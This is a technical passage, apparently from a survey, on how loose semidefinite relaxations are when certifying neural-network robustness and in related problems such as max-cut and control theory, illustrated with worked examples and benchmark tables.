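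A constant ratio holds at any depth if the relaxation only has to handle a linear first step. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) study classifiers that project the image onto a lower-dimensional subspace and then apply an arbitrary network. To extend a certificate from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ alterations, they need only the maximum length of a projected ℓ∞ alteration. Semidefinite relaxation bounds this length within a factor of √(π/2), and their faster algorithm returns a valid upper bound even if it stops early.

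### Quadratic classifiers

A classifier can also decide by the sign of a quadratic function g(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx + c. The constant c, like a network's output bias, makes a ratio of values useless here. In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) instead measure the error in the size of the input change. For an input with n coordinates, their algorithm either proves that no change of at most δ per coordinate alters the classification, or with high probability finds one of at most a constant times δ√(log n) per coordinate that does.

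The algorithm solves the relaxation for changes of at most δ. If the resulting bound rules out a change of sign, the bound is a certificate. Otherwise, the algorithm rounds the solution by adding Gaussian noise to each variable's component along the vector for the constant 1. The average objective value after rounding equals SDP, and a single draw reaches this average with at least a constant probability. Each coordinate has a mean of at most δ in absolute value and a standard deviation of at most δ, so the largest of the n coordinates is usually of order δ√(log n). The constant c shifts the relaxed and rounded values equally, so it does not affect the argument.

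A better factor than √(log n) seems unlikely. A factor of γ in the size of the alteration would give a ratio of order γ² for maximizing quadratic forms with zero diagonal over vectors of signs, and the best known ratio for that problem is log n.

Awasthi and colleagues designed a similar relaxation for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but its guarantee holds only if the relaxed solution meets certain conditions. They left open whether some property of the network itself could ensure these conditions. In their experiments on an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons, rounding still found successful alterations, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, for 244 of 800 images on which a standard gradient-based attack had failed.

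## From a ratio to a safety decision

A relaxation certifies a network when its upper bound on the worst output is below zero. An approximation ratio compares two positive numbers, and its size depends on where the objective's zero is set. The position of zero matters for certificates because it separates safe from unsafe.

### Moving the zero

Maximum cut shows the effect most clearly. If the edge weights add up to 1, the objective is ½ − ½ Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. The constant ½ is the share of the weight cut on average when coin flips assign the vertices to sides. Khot and O'Donnell (2009), in *SDP gaps and UGC-hardness for Max-Cut-Gain*, drop this constant and study how much a cut gains over coin flips. On a graph whose largest cut has 55 percent of the weight, Goemans and Williamson's ratio guarantees only 0.878 · 0.55, or about 48 percent, which is less than the 50 percent that coin flips cut on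 average.

For every small ε, Khot and O'Donnell construct a graph on which the relaxation gives about 1/2 + ε while the largest cut is at most 1/2 + Cε/log(1/ε), for some constant C. As ε shrinks, SDP/OPT on these graphs tends to 1, but the ratio of the two gains over 1/2 is at least of order log(1/ε), which grows without bound. Moses Charikar and Anthony Wirth had already proved that the ratio of gains never grows faster than this.

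The 5-cycle allows exact numbers. Its largest cut has 80 percent of the edges and its relaxation gives 90.5 percent.

| Objective | OPT | SDP | SDP − OPT | SDP/OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of edges cut | 0.800 | 0.905 | 0.105 | 1.13 |
| Share minus 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.405 | 0.105 | 1.35 |
| Share minus 0.75 | 0.050 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 3.09 |
| Share minus 0.85 | −0.050 | 0.055 | 0.105 | not defined |

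The last row corresponds to proving that no cut contains 85 percent of the edges. This is true, but the relaxation does not prove it.

The two-neuron network solved earlier, with OPT = 2 and SDP ≈ 2.414, behaves in the same way. Adding an output bias of −2.1 changes these values to −0.1 and 0.314, so the network is safe but the relaxation cannot certify it. The same happens for every bias between −2 and −2.414. A bound of the form SDP ≤ ρ · OPT does not rule this out, because it applies only when OPT is positive. No theorem can guarantee that SDP is negative whenever OPT is negative, because this network is a counterexample.

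Because SDP is never below OPT, looseness can prevent the relaxation from certifying a safe network, but it can't produce a certificate for an unsafe one. (If a solver stops early, though, the value of its unfinished matrix X may lie below SDP and proves nothing.)

### Measuring from the clean output

A ratio becomes useful if we measure from the network's output at the unaltered input instead of from zero. Let M be the clean margin, so this output is −M, and let D(r) be the largest increase in the output that an alteration of size at most r can cause. Leaving the input alone is allowed, so D(r) is never negative. The network is safe at radius r exactly when D(r) < M.

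Constants pass through the relaxation unchanged. Its bound on the output is therefore D̂(r) − M, where D̂(r) is its bound on the increase, and the split requires no extra computation. If a theorem guarantees D̂(r) ≤ κD(r), the relaxation certifies the network whenever

κD(r) < M.

When the worst increase is between M/κ and M, the network is safe but the relaxation may fail to certify it.

How much this reduces the certified radius depends on how D grows with r. Let r* be the attainable radius, where D(r*) = M. If D(r) = Lr, then r* = M/L, and the relaxation certifies every radius below M/(κL) = r*/κ. If D(r) = Cr², it certifies every radius below r*/√κ, since κCr² < M for those radii.

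In the two-neuron network with bias −2.1, take the input (0, 0) and let each coordinate change by at most r. The clean margin is 2.1, the true worst increase is 2r, and the relaxation's bound on that increase is 2.414r. The network is safe up to r = 1.05, but the relaxation certifies it only up to r = 0.870, 83 percent of that radius (1/1.207). The failure described above was at r = 1, between these two radii.

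For networks with one hidden layer, the relaxation's bound is provably at most 1.253 times the exact formal Lipschitz constant for ℓ2 alterations, and at most 1.783 times for ℓ∞ alterations. Because a Lipschitz bound grows linearly with the radius, the relaxation certifies at least about 80 percent of the radius that the exact formal constant would certify for ℓ2, and at least 56 percent for ℓ∞. If the exact constant would certify ℓ∞ pixel changes of up to 0.1, the relaxation certifies changes of up to at least 0.056. The true safe radius may be much larger than either.

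The factor 38.2 is only an illustration here, because it is the logarithmic limit for 10,000 ellipsoids with a common center and no theorem extends it to ReLU constraints. If it held for a network whose worst increase was linear in the radius, the certified radius would be at least 2.6 percent of the attainable radius. In the problem the theorem covers, the objective is a quadratic form, so enlarging all the ellipsoids by a factor t multiplies both OPT and SDP by t². The guaranteed share is therefore 1/√38.2, or about 16 percent.

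Real networks need not follow either growth law. Suppose the worst increase reaches 60 percent of the margin at radius 0.01 and the full margin at 0.1. With κ = 1.783, the guarantee holds only while the increase is below 56 percent of the margin, so it ends before radius 0.01, a tenth of the attainable radius. If D is convex, however, the guarantee always covers at least 1/κ of the attainable radius, because D(r*/κ) is at most D(r*)/κ.

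Splitting off the margin also doesn't give a ratio for networks that had none. The hardness result for clique networks with a second hidden layer still applies, because their output is 0 at a suitable clean input, so the worst increase equals the maximum output.

### Errors measured against the range

Another way to remove the dependence on the constant is to compare the error with the distance between the problem's maximum and its minimum. Write MIN for the minimum. The range-relative accuracy of an estimate E is

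|E − OPT| / (OPT − MIN).

Adding a constant to the objective changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. A smaller error is better, and Nesterov (1999) points out in *Global quadratic optimization on the sets with simplex structure* that the value of any feasible point has an error of at most 1. An error of 4/7 is therefore only a modest improvement on having no information.

In his earlier work on conic relaxation, Nesterov proved constant limits on this error for any quadratic form, indefinite or not, under convex constraints on the squared variables. Over signs, the proof takes only a few lines. Let LOW be the lower bound on MIN that comes from relaxing the minimization problem. The multipliers that prove it are numbers λᵢ that add up to LOW, for which A minus the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ is positive semidefinite. For sign vectors, this new matrix has the objective value xᵀAx −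 LOW. Subtracting the constant LOW has made the objective positive semidefinite, so the π/2 theorem applies:

OPT − LOW ≥ (2/π)(SDP − LOW).

The same argument applied to −A gives SDP − MIN ≥ (2/π)(SDP − LOW). OPT therefore lies in the top 36.3 percent of the interval from LOW to SDP, and MIN in the bottom 36.3 percent.

The point 2/π of the way up this interval is never above OPT, and its error is at most π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.571 of the range, just under 4/7. Yinyu Ye's *Approximating quadratic programming with bound and quadratic constraints* (1999) gives an efficient method for finding a solution with error at most 4/7 under bounds on the variables and simple quadratic constraints. Choosing a point somewhat higher in the interval lowers Nesterov's constant to 2/5, and using the diagonal of A lowers it to 12/37 ≈ 0.324.

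None of these improved estimates can serve as a certificate, because none is guaranteed to be at least OPT. For SDP itself, the two inequalities above allow an error of up to 1.33 times the range. Nesterov's sharper inequalities, which use the diagonal, reduce this to about 0.96.

The constants don't grow with the number of constraints, because rounding never violates a constraint on the squares. This is compatible with the logarithmic ratio for indefinite objectives over the cube, because the range can be far larger than OPT. In the earlier example where every coefficient is −1, 100 signs give a maximum of 100 and a minimum of −9,900. An error of 0.96 times the range would be 9,600, or 96 times the maximum. The relaxation is exact for this problem, but you can't tell that from the constant.

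A wide output range makes such a guarantee useless near a threshold. Suppose the factor 0.96 applied to a network whose outputs lie between −2 and −1. The bound would be at most −0.04, so the relaxation would certify the network. If the outputs lay between −20 and −1, the bound could be as high as 17.2, and the guarantee would no longer ensure certification. The worst output is −1 in both cases, and the second network differs only in being safer on its safest inputs. The ratio measured from the clean output avoids this problem because it does not depend on how far the output can fall.

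Nesterov's constants do not apply to networks anyway, because a network's constraints also contain products of different variables and linear terms. He shows that a single linear equation can make the range-relative error infinite, and his construction already works with three signs:

maximize −x₁x₃ subject to 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = 3.

Only (1, −1, 1) satisfies the equation, so the maximum and the minimum are both −1 and the range is 0. The relaxation requires the average of (4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)² to be 9. A mix of (1, −1, −1), where the sum is 1, and (1, 1, −1), where it is 5, meets this requirement with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, since 2/3 + 25/3 = 9. Both vectors have −x₁x₃ = 1, so SDP is 1, which is 2 above the true maximum.

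### Uncertain matrices in control

Control engineers ask how far the parameters of a system can drift before some guarantee fails, so they often express looseness directly as a factor on the radius. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *On Tractable Approximations of Uncertain Linear Matrix Inequalities Affected by Interval Uncertainty*, study this form of the question:

Is A₀ + u₁A₁ + … + u_LA_L positive semidefinite whenever every |uₗ| ≤ ρ?

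This is called the matrix cube problem, and it is NP-hard even if each of the matrices A₁, …, A_L has rank at most 2. A sufficient condition that can be checked efficiently is that there exist matrices X₁, …, X_L such that A₀ − ρ Σ Xₗ is positive semidefinite and, for every l, so are Xₗ − Aₗ and Xₗ + Aₗ. Each Xₗ is then an upper bound on both Aₗ and −Aₗ, so subtracting ρXₗ covers the worst case for that term with either sign.

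Their matrix cube theorem limits the loss to a factor ϑ that depends only on the largest rank among A₁, …, A_L. This factor is 1 for rank 1, π/2 for rank 2, about 1.73 for rank 3 and 2 for rank 4, and it is at most (π/2)√k for rank k. The efficient condition therefore holds up to the full true radius for rank 1, and up to at least 64, 58 and 50 percent of it for ranks 2, 3 and 4, however many uncertain terms there are.

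The proof shows why their number doesn't matter. If the condition fails at ρ, duality gives a positive semidefinite matrix W with

ρ Σ sₗ > ⟨A₀, W⟩,

where sₗ is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of W^(1/2)AₗW^(1/2). Draw a Gaussian vector ξ with covariance W. The average of ξᵀA₀ξ is ⟨A₀, W⟩, and the average of |ξᵀAₗξ| is at least sₗ/ϑ. On average, then, ϑρ Σ |ξᵀAₗξ| exceeds ξᵀA₀ξ, so it does for some particular ξ. Setting each uₗ to ϑρ or −ϑρ, with the sign that makes its term negative, gives a matrix that is not positive semidefinite.

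Only a sum has to be large here, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the proof doesn't have to add up failure probabilities as in the logarithmic theorem. The factor depends on the rank because positive and negative eigenvalues of Aₗ can partly cancel in ξᵀAₗξ. For rank 2, the worst case has eigenvalues ½ and −½. The average of ½|g₁² − g₂²| for two independent standard Gaussians g₁ and g₂ is 2/π, which gives the factor π/2.

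Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2004) explain in *On Approximate Robust Counterparts of Uncertain Semidefinite and Conic Quadratic Programs* that the theorem leads to another proof of Nesterov's π/2 bound. For a matrix Q with only positive eigenvalues, let OPT be the maximum of xᵀQx over the cube. Then 1/OPT is the largest ρ for which Q⁻¹ stays positive semidefinite under every symmetric change of up to ρ in each entry. The efficient condition gives 1/SDP instead. Changing one entry and its mirror image is a change of rank at most 2, so the theorem bounds SDP/OPT by π/2.

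For example, let Q be the 3-by-3 matrix with 3 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Then OPT is 11 and SDP is 12. The inverse of Q has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere, and it tolerates changes of up to 1/11 ≈ 0.091 in every entry. The efficient condition proves this up to 1/12 ≈ 0.083. The two radii differ by the same factor as SDP and OPT, 12/11.

The main application is to systems dx/dt = A(t)x, where engineers know each entry of A(t) only to within an interval. A quadratic Lyapunov function, a positive definite form xᵀPx that decreases along every trajectory, proves that such a system settles to zero. The same form must work for every corner matrix, in which each entry is at an endpoint of its interval. A 10-by-10 system with 100 uncertain entries has 2¹⁰⁰ corner matrices, too many to check individually. However, changing one entry of A changes the condition on P by a matrix of rank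 at most 2. The efficient method is therefore guaranteed to find a common Lyapunov function when the uncertainty radius is up to about 64 percent of the largest radius at which one exists.

*Extended Matrix Cube Theorems with Applications to μ-Theory in Control* (Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos, 2003) allows each uncertain block to be a full matrix of bounded norm. The factor is still π/2 for real blocks and is 4/π, or about 1.27, for complex ones, regardless of the size or number of the blocks. It grows only if the same unknown number repeats within a block, and then at most with the square root of the number of repetitions.

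### The structured singular value

The structured singular value, a related quantity from control theory, has no such constant. Suppose a system M is in a feedback loop with an unknown complex diagonal matrix Δ whose entries have absolute value at most r. The loop can lose stability when x = ΔMx for some nonzero x. The structured singular value μ(M) is the reciprocal of the smallest r at which this is possible.

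Such a Δ exists exactly when some nonzero x satisfies

|xᵢ| ≤ r|(Mx)ᵢ| for every i.

After squaring, these are n indefinite quadratic inequalities that the same vector must satisfy. The standard upper bound on μ comes from an S-procedure proof that no nonzero vector does. The proof requires positive multipliers dᵢ² that make Σ dᵢ²(|xᵢ|² − r²|(Mx)ᵢ|²) positive for every nonzero x. Finding the best bound is equivalent to rescaling the coordinates by a diagonal matrix D to make the norm of DMD⁻¹ as small as possible. For the matrix with rows (1, R) and (0, 1), the norm is about R when R is large, but scaling down the first coordinate brings the bound arbitrarily close to the true value, μ = 1.

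The bound is exact for up to three diagonal entries. For other structures, it is guaranteed to be exact if and only if the number of full complex blocks plus twice the number of repeated scalar blocks is at most 3 (Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu, 1997, *A Dual Formulation of Mixed and on the Losslessness of Scaling*).

With more blocks, Megretski (1993) proved in *On the gap between structured singular values and their upper bounds* that the ratio of the bound to μ grows at most linearly with the number of blocks. The ratio was never large in numerical experiments, and some researchers conjectured that it never exceeds a constant, perhaps 2. Treil disproved this in *The Gap Between Complex Structured Singular Value µ and Its Upper Bound* by constructing matrices of growing size for which the ratio grows without bound. The construction starts from an integral operator on a smooth closed curve.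 The operator's structured singular value is 1 for every such curve, but its upper bound grows as more of the curve's length is packed into a small disc. Treil then replaces the curve with finitely many short arcs to obtain matrices. This doesn't give a rate of growth, but Treil suspected that it is logarithmic.

So the share of the true radius that the bound certifies can be arbitrarily small. But Ben-Tal and colleagues proved that the same bound certifies at least π/4, or about 79 percent, of the largest radius at which all the perturbed systems x(t + 1) = MΔx(t) share a quadratic Lyapunov function. The loss relative to the true radius is unlimited because the bound requires one Lyapunov function for all perturbations, when each system could have its own.

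Uncertain physical parameters, such as a mass or a resistance, are real numbers, and the real version of μ is even harder to approximate. Fu proved in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* that deciding whether the real μ is zero is NP-hard. An upper bound within any finite factor of μ would be zero exactly when μ is. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee such a bound, even if the factor may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

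## Gaps measured on random problems and trained networks

For some kinds of random problems, mathematicians know the typical ratio of SDP to OPT exactly. For trained networks of realistic size, OPT is usually unknown, so researchers compare the certified bound with the best attack they can find.

### A random objective over the cube

Let W be a random symmetric n-by-n matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians, with variance 1/n off the diagonal and 2/n on it. The problem is to maximize xᵀWx over vectors x with n entries of ±1. Physicists study it as the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a disordered magnet. For large n, *Average-case complexity in statistical inference* (2025) gives OPT/n as about 1.5264, and *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick via Planted Affine Planes* (2020) notes that SDP/n tends to 2. The ratio SDP/OPT is therefore about 1.31.

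The value 2 is the largest eigenvalue of W, and equal multipliers on the n constraints prove that SDP/n is at most 2. The relaxation nearly reaches this bound when X is 100 times the projection onto the span of the eigenvectors for the top 1 percent of the eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of W point in random directions, so the diagonal entries of X are all close to 1. The objective value is n times the average of those top eigenvalues, which is about 1.92n. A smaller percentage brings it closer to 2n.

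For indefinite objectives over the cube, the worst ratio of the relaxation's value to the true optimum grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, n. The proved upper bound is about 28 for a million variables. On random problems, the ratio stays at about 1.31 for any large n. The error on these problems is 0.155 as a fraction of the range from −1.526 to 1.526, while Nesterov's π/2 theorem implies an upper bound of 1.33.

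On these random matrices, rounding the relaxation's solution reaches only 4/π ≈ 1.273, or 83 percent of OPT, according to the survey *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (2026). The survey also covers the sum-of-squares hierarchy, which strengthens the relaxation by adding variables for products of up to k signs, with the constraints that such products must satisfy. The bound here stays at 2 even if k grows as a small power of n, which already makes the relaxation far too large to solve.

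There is also evidence that no efficient certificate can beat 2. Researchers constructed a second kind of random matrix, for which OPT/n is close to 2, and showed that a broad class of algorithms cannot distinguish the two kinds. An upper bound valid for every matrix must be at least about 2 on the second kind, so a bound clearly below 2 on the first kind would distinguish them. Finding a good x is easier than certifying a bound. Under a widely believed conjecture, an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum of 1.526 on the first kind, while every known efficient certificate gives a bound 31 percent too high.

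The survey notes that the same constant applies to balanced splits of random graphs with many edges per vertex on average. With an average of 100 edges per vertex, the best balanced split cuts about 57.6 percent of the edges, and the relaxation gives about 60 percent. The ratio is only 1.04 because a random split already cuts about half the edges. The ratio of the gains over one half is again 1.31.

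### Random minimization problems

The theorem with the fastest-growing ratio concerns minimizing ‖x‖² subject to m constraints of the form xᵀAᵢx ≥ 1. Luo, Sidiropoulos and colleagues proved in *Approximation Bounds for Quadratic Optimization with Homogeneous Quadratic Constraints* (2006) that OPT/SDP is at most 27m²/π for real variables and 8m for complex ones. They applied it to a transmitter with n antennas that must reach m receivers with as little power as possible. The complex bound applies there because signals have a phase as well as a strength.

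The complex limit is lower because a complex Gaussian variable is less likely than a real one to be close to zero. Its two independent parts must both be small, so the probability that its squared magnitude is below δ is about δ, compared with order √δ for a real variable. The rounded vector therefore needs less scaling up.

For 24 receivers and 8 antennas with random complex Gaussian channels, the average ratio was under 3, compared with a proved limit of 192. This is far below the limit, but a ratio of up to 3 is not "typically close to 1", which is how He and colleagues summarize these simulations. The ratio was 1 in every simulated problem where all channel coefficients had positive real and imaginary parts, and in more than half of the problems that used measurements from telephone lines.

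A theorem by Luo and colleagues partly explains the positive case. If the phases of each receiver's coefficients all lie within an angle φ of some common direction, the ratio is at most 1/cos 2φ, which is 2 for φ = 30°. Coefficients with positive real and imaginary parts can spread over almost a quarter circle, so φ can approach 45°. The bound can then become arbitrarily large, even though the observed ratio was 1.

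### Where a network's gap comes from

In the relaxation of a network, let s be the vector that replaces a neuron's weighted sum, and let σ be its component along e, the unit vector for the constant 1. The equation z² = zs places the neuron's output vector on the sphere that has s as a diameter. The output's component along e is then at most (σ + ‖s‖)/2, whereas a real neuron with weighted sum σ would output max(0, σ). The difference is at most

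(‖s‖ − |σ|)/2.

A neuron's contribution to the gap is zero if s lies along e. In *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, Ma and Sojoudi (2020) describe this contribution as the height of a spherical cap, following Zhang's geometric analysis from the same year. In the two-neuron network solved earlier, both weighted sums have length √2 and component 1 along e. Each neuron adds 0.207, which accounts for the whole gap of 0.414.

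In a deeper network, each layer's output vectors enter the next layer's weighted sums. If those vectors point away from e, the sums usually do too, and the excess can build up. Zhang proved that, under mild assumptions, the relaxation is exact for a least-squares version of the attack problem with one hidden layer, and explained why it is usually loose with several. With the usual linear objective, the relaxation can be loose even for one hidden layer, as in the two-neuron network.

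The shape of the input set matters as well. Azuma and colleagues derived conditions under which the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer when the inputs fill an ellipsoid. For a box, they reduce the question to single neurons, but only when the weight matrix is diagonal, so that each neuron sees just one input. The two-neuron network has a box and a weight matrix that is not diagonal. If we replace its box with the disk x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, the relaxation becomes exact. By the formula above, its value is at most

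(2σ₁ + ‖s₁‖ + ‖s₂‖)/2,

where σ₁ is now the component of the vector for x₁. The squared lengths of s₁ and s₂ add up to at most 2, so the lengths themselves add up to at most 2, and the whole expression is at most 2. The network reaches 2 at the input (1, 0).

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) traces the gap to the inequalities. Any relaxed matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces. An equality such as "this neuron's weighted sum is wᵀx + b" holds in every piece if the relaxation imposes both the equation and its square. An inequality such as z ≥ 0 holds only on average, so negative outputs in some pieces can be offset by positive outputs in others. Requiring every piece to be nonnegative would make the problem exact, but also NP-hard.

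A weaker requirement is that products of nonnegative quantities stay nonnegative in the matrix. This is enough to correct the bound for the single neuron z = max(0, x) with x between −5 and 1, for which the standard relaxation gave 9/8 instead of 1. Both z and 1 − x are nonnegative, so the entry for zx is at most z. The neuron's equation makes the entries for z² and zx equal, so z² ≤ z and the relaxed maximum is 1. Not every product helps, since Ma and Sojoudi proved that the relaxation already implies the constraint from squaring z − s.

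### Random networks

For the random networks on which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang compared the linear and semidefinite bounds in 2018, the formula for a single neuron also shows how both bounds compare with the true optimum. Take d inputs between −1 and 1 and one hidden layer of m neurons, with random input weights of 1 and −1, output weights of 1 and no biases. Let W be the matrix of input weights. Adding the formula over all neurons gives

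SDP ≤ ½ Σ σᵢ + ½ Σ ‖sᵢ‖.

The first sum is at most the sum of the absolute values of W's column sums, which is about 0.80·d√m. The largest singular value of W is about √m + √d, and the second sum is at most √(md) times that, or about m√d + d√m.

For a lower bound on OPT, set each input to the sign of its column sum. The weighted sums then behave like Gaussian variables with mean 0.80·d/√m and variance d, and adding up their positive parts gives the output. For 784 inputs and 500 neurons, the results are:

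| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| OPT | at least about 15,200 |
| Semidefinite bound | at most about 22,800 |
| Linear bound | at least 196,000 |

The semidefinite bound is at most 1.5 times OPT, and the linear bound is at least 8.6 times OPT. For other large values of d and m, the semidefinite bound is at most about 1.53 times OPT, although the number of constraints grows with both d and m. The output at the input 0 is 0, so this ratio is measured from the clean output. With an output bias of −M, the semidefinite relaxation would certify at least 65 percent of the attainable radius around the input 0.

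This calculation relies on random weights and an input box centered at 0, and neither assumption holds for a trained network evaluated on real images.

### Capping the gap on one instance

For a trained network one can compute two numbers, a certified upper bound U on the worst output and the output A that the best attack achieves. The attack uses an actual allowed input, so

U ≥ SDP ≥ OPT ≥ A.

The relaxation gap SDP − OPT is therefore at most U − A. This difference also includes the solver's error, U − SDP, and the attack's shortfall, OPT − A, so it can be large even when the relaxation is tight.

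A standard attack on the two-neuron network follows the gradient of the output uphill and returns to the allowed set whenever it leaves it. If the attack starts at (−0.5, 0), where both neurons are inactive, the gradient is zero, so it stops with A = 0. The cap is then 2.414, nearly six times the true gap. From starting points in three quarters of the square, the attack reaches the true maximum of 2, and the cap equals the true gap. With ten random starting points, the chance that all of them fail is about one in a million. Large networks have no such guarantee, but restarts take little computation and can only lower the cap.

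The same two numbers limit the ratio measured from the clean output. If M is the clean margin, the true worst increase is at least A + M and the relaxation's bound on it is at most U + M. When A + M is positive, the ratio on this instance is at most

(U + M)/(A + M).

Suppose the clean margin is 4, an attack lowers it to 1, and the certificate guarantees only that it stays at or above −0.5. The true minimum lies between −0.5 and 1, so the relaxation gap is at most 1.5. The certificate allows a drop in margin of 4.5, and the attack achieves a drop of 3, so the ratio of the certified drop to the true one is at most 4.5/3 = 1.5. The network may be safe on this input, but we can't tell from these bounds. This calculation works for any network, but unlike a theorem, its result holds only for the input tested.

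### Certified images and attacks

Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, compared certificates with attacks on three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Storing the full matrix X takes a lot of memory, so they wrote it as a product UUᵀ, where U has at most ten columns. This makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver could stop at a poor solution. They took only the multipliers from the solver and computed the bound from the dual, because any multipliers give a valid certificate there.

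The tests used the first 1,000 correctly classified images at each ℓ2 radius. The third column of the table counts the images for which a gradient attack failed, and no method can certify more than that number. The next two columns count the images certified by the semidefinite relaxation with and without intervals for the hidden neurons. Branch and bound, which splits undecided neurons into active and inactive cases, ran for at most 300 seconds per image.

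| Training | ℓ2 radius | Attack failed | SDP with intervals | SDP without | Branch and bound | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 757 | 672 | 209 |
| Adversarial | 1.3 | 614 | 569 | 559 | 399 | 25 |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 392 | 248 | 11 |
| On a linear bound | 1.0 | 755 | 730 | 708 | 641 | 411 |
| On a linear bound | 1.3 | 612 | 514 | 474 | 430 | 61 |
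| On a linear bound | 1.5 | 505 | 391 | 350 | 316 | 23 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 911 | 866 | 797 | 728 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 732 | 696 | 534 | 424 | 232 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 187 | 124 | 37 |

For the adversarially trained network, 12 images at radius 1.0 and 60 at radius 1.5 were neither successfully attacked nor certified by the relaxation. Some of these images may be unsafe even though the attack failed, so the counts are upper bounds on the number of safe images that the relaxation failed to certify.

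These counts depend on each image's margin as well as on the gap. A quite loose relaxation can still certify an image with a large margin, and a nearly exact one may not certify an image with a tiny margin. Chiu and Zhang therefore also averaged the bounds over 90 cases, the nine wrong classes for each of ten images. The average bound stayed close to the average attack value while the attack left a positive margin, which is the range that matters for certification, and became looser at larger radii.

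The training method affects the gap differently for each relaxation. The last row for each network allows a fair comparison because the attack failed on a similar number of images. The semidefinite relaxation left 13 percent of those images undecided for the adversarially trained network, 23 percent for the one trained on a linear bound and 21 percent for the ordinary one. Training on a linear bound helped the linear certificate most. At radius 1.0, the linear certificate covered 411 images on that network, almost twice as many as on the adversarially trained one. Each training method was tested on only one network, so small differences may be due to chance.

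The intervals matter much more for the ordinary network. Removing them reduced its certified images from 381 to 187 at radius 0.7, while the adversarially trained network's fell from 411 to 392 at radius 1.5.

### Larger networks

The full semidefinite relaxation takes too long to solve for large networks. Most fast verifiers instead use bound propagation, which carries linear upper and lower bounds from layer to layer. This works well when each pixel may vary separately, but for ℓ2 alterations it first encloses the ball of allowed inputs in a box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface.

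Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, use a semidefinite relaxation to correct the constant term of these linear bounds, at the cost of one extra parameter per layer. A single layer of ReLUs shows the effect. Let n inputs lie in the unit ball around 0, and bound the sum of max(0, xᵢ). The true maximum is √n. Bound propagation uses

Σ max(0, xᵢ) ≤ ½ Σ xᵢ + n/2,

which is correct on the whole box. On the ball, √n/2 can replace n/2. For n = 100, the first version gives an upper bound of 55 and the second gives 10, which is exact.

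The constant term improves by a factor of √n in this example, and Chiu and colleagues proved that this is the largest possible improvement for one ReLU layer and a ball centered at 0. They have no such formula for other centers or several layers. The factor compares two upper bounds, so it does not limit how far either one can be from OPT.

They retrained the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, then tested the method on 200 images per network. The table gives percentages of all the images tested. The attack column shows how many the network still classified correctly under attack. The last column gives the best result among several bound-propagation methods, most of which also use branch and bound.

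| Network | Attack | SDP-CROWN | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 32.5 | 41 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 84.5 | 81.5 | 19.5 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 84 | 79.5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 55.5 | 49 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 47 | 42.5 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 52.5 | 43.5 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 50.5 | 46 | 31.5 |
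| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5 | 63.5 | 6 |

The last network classifies small color photographs and has about 65,000 neurons, far too many for the full relaxation. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and left 9 percent of the images undecided. The retraining explains part of this success, since even a simple Lipschitz bound certified 47.5 percent of the images.

The full semidefinite relaxation could run only on the network in the first row. It certified 53 percent, almost the upper bound set by the attack, but took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5 percent in 2.5 seconds. Most of the shortfall on this network therefore comes from SDP-CROWN's approximations, and the underlying relaxation is nearly tight. Nobody has separated these two sources of error for the other networks.

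### When the solver fails

A certificate can also fail because the solver cannot solve the relaxation. Ueda and colleagues found that the problems are no longer strictly feasible for networks with about ten or more layers, and measured how this affects verifiers. They used full-size MNIST images and networks with 20 neurons per layer, and counted a problem as solved if the solver's upper and lower values agreed to within 10⁻⁶. The table gives the percentage of problems solved using the original relaxation, LayerSDP (a later version that exploits the layer structure), and the original relaxation without intervals for the hidden neurons.

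| Layers | Original | LayerSDP | Without hidden intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 98 | 82 | 100 |
| 10 | 14 | 2 | 100 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

These networks have at most 320 hidden neurons, so size alone does not explain the failures.

A single neuron can force the smallest eigenvalue of X to be zero or close to it. If a neuron's output z lies between 0 and u, the interval constraint is z² ≤ uz, which forces the diagonal entry for z² to be at most u². The smallest eigenvalue of X is at most its smallest diagonal entry, so it is also at most u². If u is 0, no feasible matrix has only positive eigenvalues, and if u is 0.0001, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 10⁻⁸. Removing neurons that are always inactive helps, but finding all of them is about as hard as the original problem. Small weights have a similar effect because they keep the neuron's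 diagonal entry small even without an interval constraint.

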